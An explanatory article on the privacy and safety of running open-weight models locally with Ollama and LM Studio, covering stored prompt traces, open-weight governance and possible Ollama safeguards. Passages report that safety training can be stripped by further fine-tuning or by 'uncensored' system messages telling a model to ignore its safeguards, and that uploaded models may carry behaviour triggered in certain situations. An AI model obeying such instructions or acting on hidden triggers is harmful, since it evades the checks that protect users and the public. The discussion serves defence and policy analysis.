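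Ollama keeps typed prompts in an ordinary text file. Its manifests show which models the user downloaded, and its logs can show when the server started, loaded a model or received a request. If the user has turned on detailed logging, the logs may contain whole prompts and replies. Prompts sent through the API are missing from the text file, but they may be stored elsewhere, because many of the chat programs that connect to Ollama keep conversations in their own databases.

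LM Studio left the most complete record. It can keep text from documents that the user added to a chat, even after the user has deleted the originals. This is partly because a program has to save old chats to let people return to them.

The tests used Ollama 0.11.8, from August 2025, and newer versions may store different files. The tests still show that a local prompt is private from the model's developer, but not necessarily from an employer, a thief or anyone else who gets access to the computer. Police may be able to read it with a warrant. Local use solves the main problem for a hospital worried about sending patient records to an AI company, but it could give someone who shares a laptop with an abusive partner a false sense of safety.

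### What can a developer no longer do?

These traces also matter for AI safety, because they may be the only record of how somebody used a local model. When a company runs a closed model on its own servers, it can look for suspicious requests, limit how many requests a customer sends, and close the account. It can also add a safeguard for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a provider can cut off access. DeepSeek cannot withdraw a model that people have already copied to their own disks.

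A developer's safety training also becomes easier to undo. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Others try changing the system message. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about one in 870 hosts, though the scan could see only some of the instructions. Removing safeguards doesn't prove criminal intent, since novelists and security researchers also run into refusals.

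Providers can detect misuse of models that run on their own servers, even when they fail to prevent it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used AI agents to do 80 per cent of the work in a hacking campaign, according to MEXC. The group used a closed model on Anthropic's servers, so the company was able to detect the campaign and tell others about it. If the group had used an open model on its own hardware, no AI company would have seen the requests.

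For the same reason, nobody can say how common the misuse of local models is. The server scans show where models are available to strangers, and the decoys show that people look for them, but neither measures the harm that follows. Few people can notice misuse when it happens, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

### The arguments for and against open weights

The first argument for releasing weights is privacy, which matters more to many organisations than the traces on their own disks. Open weights also help outside researchers, who can study the calculations inside a model, alter it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. With a closed model, researchers can see only what the developer chooses to show, and the developer may retire the model before anyone can check the results.

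Supporters also argue that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI. No company can cut off a model that people run themselves, but users still depend on a few developers for the models themselves. SentinelLABS found that Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 ranked first, second and third however it counted them. It calls this a "governance inversion", in which responsibility for using the models safely is spread across thousands of homes and offices, while all of them depend on decisions by a handful of developers. Nearly half of the hosts also used the same 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, so one flaw in handling it could affect many machines at once.

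The strongest argument against releasing a model is that release is permanent. If a developer later discovers that its model is unusually good at helping attackers, it can publish a safer version but can't recall the first. This may not matter much for a small model that writes slightly better spam, because criminals already have other ways to write spam. It matters more as open models become able to find and exploit security flaws.

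The UK government's AI Security Institute found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber security. If that lag holds, governments and software companies have roughly half a year to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. After that, anyone with enough hardware may be able to run a similar model without supervision. Testing before release is therefore much more important for open models than for closed ones, and only the developer can do it in time.

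SentinelLABS says the features that make open weights hard to govern also make research and flexible use possible. It calls for developers to keep monitoring how people use their models after release, and for better ways to report flaws and coordinate responses to misuse. These measures seem reasonable for today's smaller models, but they would be inadequate for a model that could cause a disaster within a week of its release.

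### What is Ollama responsible for?

Ollama didn't train these models or decide to publish them. If it closed, people could still download the weights from Hugging Face and run them with llama.cpp. A skilled hacking group therefore gains little from Ollama beyond saved time. Ollama helps beginners more, including the few who want to do harm, because it removes most of the technical work.

The owner of an open server makes the final mistake, but Ollama chose not to require a password, wrote the instructions and supplied the Docker example. Because Ollama has millions of users, even a small change to any of these can protect thousands of people.

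| Safeguard | What Ollama does |
|---|---|
| Local access by default | Yes, but its Docker example opens the port |
| Password for other machines | None built in |
| Security warning beside the network setting | None in the FAQ as of May 2026 |
| Checking that updates are genuine | On Macs; missing on Windows in spring 2026 |
| Account needed to publish a model | Yes |
| Way to turn off cloud models | Yes, with one setting |

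The FAQ also gives examples for making Ollama available through a web server or a tunnelling service. Cornelißen notes that these only forward requests, so the owner has to add a login separately. A beginner who copies the commands exactly could end up with a public server without knowing that it needs protection.

The Docker example would be safer with `127.0.0.1:` added before the port numbers, which would make the server reachable only from the user's own machine. People who need to share it could remove the prefix, preferably after reading a warning.

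A password would protect more people. Ollama could leave local use as it is and create a random key whenever someone opens the server to other machines. Many programs already let users enter an API key, but Ollama currently ignores it. Checking the key would break some existing setups, and users would complain. But an owner could no longer give strangers access to a server just by changing one setting.

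Uploaded models are harder to make safe. Cisco recommends checking each one against a known fingerprint or a verified source before running it. Ollama's file fingerprints can show that a download matches what the publisher uploaded, but not whether the publisher trained the model to behave badly in certain situations. A distributor can scan files for known attacks, label verified publishers and remove models after complaints. Ollama requires an account to publish models, so it can at least block a publisher's account.

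None of this would let Ollama supervise what people do with local models, and trying to do so would destroy the privacy that attracts many users. Ollama is itself the provider of its cloud service, so it can close abusers' accounts there. Its promise not to log prompts protects cloud customers but leaves the company with less evidence for deciding which accounts to close.
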